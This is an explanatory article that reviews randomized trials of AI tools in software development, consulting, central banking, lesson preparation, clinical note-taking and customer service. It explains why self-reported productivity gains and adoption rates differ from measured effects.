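Medical secretaries, receptionists and bank tellers use AI much less than their exposure scores predict. AI may help them less than the scores suggest, or they may lack a suitable tool and a manager who encourages them to use it. If access is the problem, the gaps between industries should narrow as employers provide more tools, but they could last if the benefit is small.

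Workers' own accounts suggest the benefit varies. Kemp reports that in Gallup's February 2026 survey, 65% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, and 16% called the effect extremely positive. Among employees who use AI, health care workers and people in technical and professional roles reported the strongest gains. Workers in service and office support roles were more likely to say AI had made little or no difference, or had made them less productive.

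Workers answering such a question have to guess how much they would have done without AI. Experiments estimate this from a comparison group instead.

### Why researchers assign tools at random

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can overstate or understate its benefit. In Gallup's data, leaders and graduates use AI more, and they might be just as productive without it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, customer service agents with lower ratings used an AI assistant more. Comparing users with non-users there could make AI look harmful even if it helped.

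A randomized trial avoids this by assigning the tool at random. With enough people, both groups will have about the same mix of skill, enthusiasm and helpful managers. If their results differ by more than chance would produce, the tool is the likely cause. Researchers compare everyone who was given the tool, including people who ignored it, with everyone who wasn't. Leaving out the people who ignored it would bring back the original problem, because the remaining users would be people who chose to use AI.

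*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that laboratory trials are better for isolating how a tool produces its effect, while workplace trials show how people behave in their actual jobs.

### Software development

Trials with programmers have given conflicting results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), AI coding assistants raised productivity by 26% on average, but mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

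METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, found that experienced developers in early 2025 took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they did not submit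 some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Holding back tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose that developers withheld 20% of their tasks, that AI would have halved the time on those, and that it saved 4% on the rest. If all the tasks were equally long, the true saving would be:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%

That is more than three times the measured saving. METR doesn't know how many tasks developers held back or how much AI would have helped with them, so it treats its new data as only weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

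Self-reported gains are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For March 2025, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR's experiment measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the experiment had different participants, and value is different from speed, so the results could both be true. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated AI's benefits before.

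### Consulting and finance

In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). Ni and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that performance can fall when people use AI for tasks beyond its abilities. AI can do far more now than it could during the 2023 trial, so the evidence of losses is more out of date than the general point that gains depend on the task.

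For finance, the best evidence comes from central banks. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) gave randomly chosen employees of the National Bank of Slovakia access to generative AI for tasks designed to resemble different kinds of office work. Access greatly improved both quality and efficiency. A smaller trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), covered document comprehension and data analysis, which seem similar to Andrea Tanzi's work at Bank of America. Central banks have few jobs like a bank teller's, so these trials do little to explain why tellers use AI less than financial advisors do.

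### Lesson preparation

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week trial in England that measured how long 259 science teachers spent preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. Their 68 schools were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or no generative AI. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that helped fund the trial, reports that teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of 31%. Experts who didn't know which materials involved ChatGPT found no sign that quality had suffered.

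A second trial tested Aila, an AI lesson planner built for the English curriculum, in 86 primary schools in autumn 2025. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* found that teachers spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation with Aila and 3.3 hours without it, a saving of 49 minutes or 24%. Quality was again no worse with Aila.

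The two trials had different rules for their comparison groups, so the 24% doesn't show that Aila works less well than ChatGPT. Teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group could use any other AI tool, while those in the ChatGPT trial's comparison group were supposed to avoid AI. The Aila trial therefore measured what one more tool adds for teachers who may already have a chatbot. Both groups in the Aila trial were also asked not to look for new materials on the website of Oak National Academy, which makes Aila, so some teachers in the comparison group may have spent longer on planning because they had lost a source of ready-made lessons.

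### Doctors' notes

AI scribes record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the visit note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes (Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot) or their usual methods. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and the researchers used computer logs to measure the time doctors spent on notes.

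| Scribe | Change in note time compared with usual methods | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | −9.5% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| DAX Copilot | −1.7% | −9.4% to +5.9% |

eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* gives the savings as 23 seconds per note with Nabla and five with DAX. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes with Nabla. Doctors also reported that either tool "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, so they had to check the drafts.

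The scribes seem to have done more for how doctors felt. Average scores for task load and exhaustion improved with both tools, although the intervals for Nabla narrowly included zero. According to Consultant360's summary of another randomized trial, practitioners with a scribe also became less exhausted. Participants reported these scores themselves and knew whether they had the tool, so their expectations could explain some of the improvement.

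Combining more studies doesn't give a clear estimate of the time saved. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, estimates an average effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61, so the effect could be anything from a large reduction to a substantial increase.

### Customer service and online sales

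In a four-week trial in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents in online retail, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The agents answered questions about returns, refunds and deliveries by text chat. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. An average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, so agents saved about five seconds per chat. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which suggests the assistant made the service faster and more pleasant without solving more problems.

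The averages don't show how much the effect varied between agents. Agents with low ratings before the trial improved the most, while the top fifth got worse ratings and had more customers return. Agents usually handled two or three chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well.

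Earlier research on customer support found larger gains. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI raised technical support agents' productivity by about 15%. Those agents had longer and more complicated conversations than Alibaba's agents did, which may have given AI more opportunity to help.

Fang and colleagues' seven experiments at an international online retailer mostly randomized shoppers, not workers. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, but the shoppers without it had no live help. Better search and AI-written product descriptions added 2% to 3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Product returns did not rise. So a retailer can benefit from AI even if its store staff never use it, and retail's low position in Gallup's ranking doesn't measure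 how much the industry gains.

### Who uses a tool after getting it

Giving people an AI tool doesn't ensure that they use it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, which covered 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms across industries between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meeting and document software. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the tool, but they used software logs to measure behavior.

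Over 90% of the people who received Copilot tried it in the first six months, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. The share of workers using it each week peaked at 55% at the start and settled at around 37%. In other trials, people also left their new tool unused most of the time.

| Tool | Who got it | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Office workers | 41% of weeks |
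| DAX Copilot | Doctors | 33.5% of visits |
| Nabla | Doctors | 29.5% of visits |
| Alibaba's assistant | Customer service agents | About 22% of chats |
| Aila | Primary school teachers | About 7% of lessons |

These rates matter for interpreting the results. If a tool affects only the work people use it for, then:

effect of using it ≈ effect of having it / share of work done with it

Dividing Nabla's 9.5% by 0.295 gives about 32% less time on each note it drafted. Ni and colleagues make a similar adjustment and find that using Alibaba's assistant cut the time to identify a problem by 27.6%, while having access to it cut that time by 7.9%.

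By the same formula, a 24% saving from 7% of lessons means that planning a lesson with Aila saved 3.4 times as long as an average lesson takes to prepare. That is possible only if teachers used Aila for lessons that would otherwise take much longer than average to prepare. They may have, since Aila is meant for planning from scratch and teachers often reuse old lessons. But teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so they may also have overestimated the saving.

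Even among workers who all had Copilot, average use ranged from 27% of weeks in construction and manufacturing to 48% in telecommunications. Dillon and colleagues studied only people who already relied on Microsoft's office software, so a lack of access or desk work cannot fully explain this gap. Office workers in construction may have less use for an email assistant, or their employers may do less to encourage its use.

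Use varied much more between firms than between industries, with average use ranging from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while industry explained 4.5%. Because each firm belongs to only one industry, firm must explain at least as much as industry, but not necessarily more than five times as much. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management may be responsible, though the experiment didn't randomize either.

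Two newer trials should help test that explanation. Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered an experiment with reminders and training at a large company, including for employees who have AI but don't use it in their routines. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) describes a trial of more than 700 relationship managers at a global bank's branches in Mexico and Spain. All the managers keep their AI tools, but only managers at randomly chosen branches get training. That trial runs until June 2027.

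### Whether low-use workers would gain less

Inexperienced or weaker workers often gain the most. This was true among Alibaba's agents and for junior software developers, and Aila helped newer teachers more than experienced ones. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people. The more educated people still did better in a later exercise without AI, so the tool had helped people do the task but had not made their skills equal.

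Retail and clerical workers have less formal education on average than consultants or programmers. If the same pattern held across industries, they might gain as much from AI as people who already use it, or more. But service and clerical workers reported weak gains to Gallup. One possible reason is that Alibaba's agents had an assistant designed for their task and trained on their company's chats, while an American receptionist may have only a general chatbot. Gallup's service workers also include people who spend the day on their feet, and results from text chat are a poor guide to their work.

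### Reported and measured gains

Gallup's 65% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how much more they get done. A doctor who saves 23 seconds on each note and one who saves an hour a day could both truthfully say that AI has improved their productivity. The measured effects range from programmers working more slowly in early 2025 to science teachers spending nearly a third less time on preparation.

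When studies include both workers' estimates of time saved and measurements of it, the estimates tend to be higher. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a nonrandomized pilot in which most clinicians thought a scribe saved them hours of record-keeping outside clinic each week. Computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and covered only the heaviest users, who would be expected to save most. American teachers who use AI weekly told Gallup in 2025 that they saved 5.9 hours a week, far more than the 25 and 49 minutes in the English trials. The American figure covers more kinds of work, such as grading and messages to parents, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

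Health care workers' high ratings in Gallup's survey may partly reflect feeling less burdened. DAX saved doctors no measurable time, but they reported a lighter load. Someone who finishes the day less tired could reasonably call that an improvement in productivity, even if they see the same number of patients. The scribe trials also don't cover most of the health care workers Gallup surveys, such as aides, technicians and billing clerks.

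The high ratings from technical workers match the trial results better, at least for junior developers and for tools since late 2025. In Gallup's spring 2026 survey, Kemp also found that 90% of people who used AI for seven or more purposes said it had made them more productive, compared with 45% of those who used it for one or two. Kemp warns that this doesn't show cause and effect, since people who find AI useful have more reason to try it on other tasks. A trial could settle the question by teaching additional uses to randomly chosen workers.

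Workers were much less likely to see a change in their whole organization. In February, only about one in ten employees at organizations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Similarly, workers with access in the Copilot trial spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12, but just as long in meetings, and they completed about the same number of documents. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they need colleagues to agree to shorten meetings. Dillon and colleagues didn't measure productivity directly, so they can't tell how much useful work people did with the time they saved.

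### In-person work and newer tools

The people in these trials all work largely with text, code or records. None of the trials covers cashiers, shelf stockers, machine operators, hotel cleaners or nursing aides, who are common in the industries where AI use is lowest. *AI and jobs* lists the occupations studied in earlier trials, including consultants, web developers and customer service agents, but those trials don't cover these jobs either. For most work on a shop floor or a hospital ward, there is no good experimental evidence on whether low use reflects a small benefit or a lack of suitable tools.

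Many of the results also come from old models. The Copilot trial began in 2023, Alibaba's took place in early 2024, and the doctors tested their scribes between November 2024 and January 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, and programmers now hand whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In METR's experiments, AI went from slowing programmers down to probably speeding them up in less than a year. Older results may therefore understate what the same workers would gain today, although better models wouldn't help much where people don't use their tools.

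Newer trials won't necessarily find larger effects, because comparison groups that work without AI are becoming harder to find. Programmers refuse to give it up, and teachers in the Aila trial could use other chatbots. This is less of a problem in stores, since few clerks depend on AI. A retailer adding an assistant to employees' phones, as Home Depot was doing in June 2026, could choose at random which stores get it first, then send shoppers with prepared questions to both groups of stores and compare how many got the right answer.
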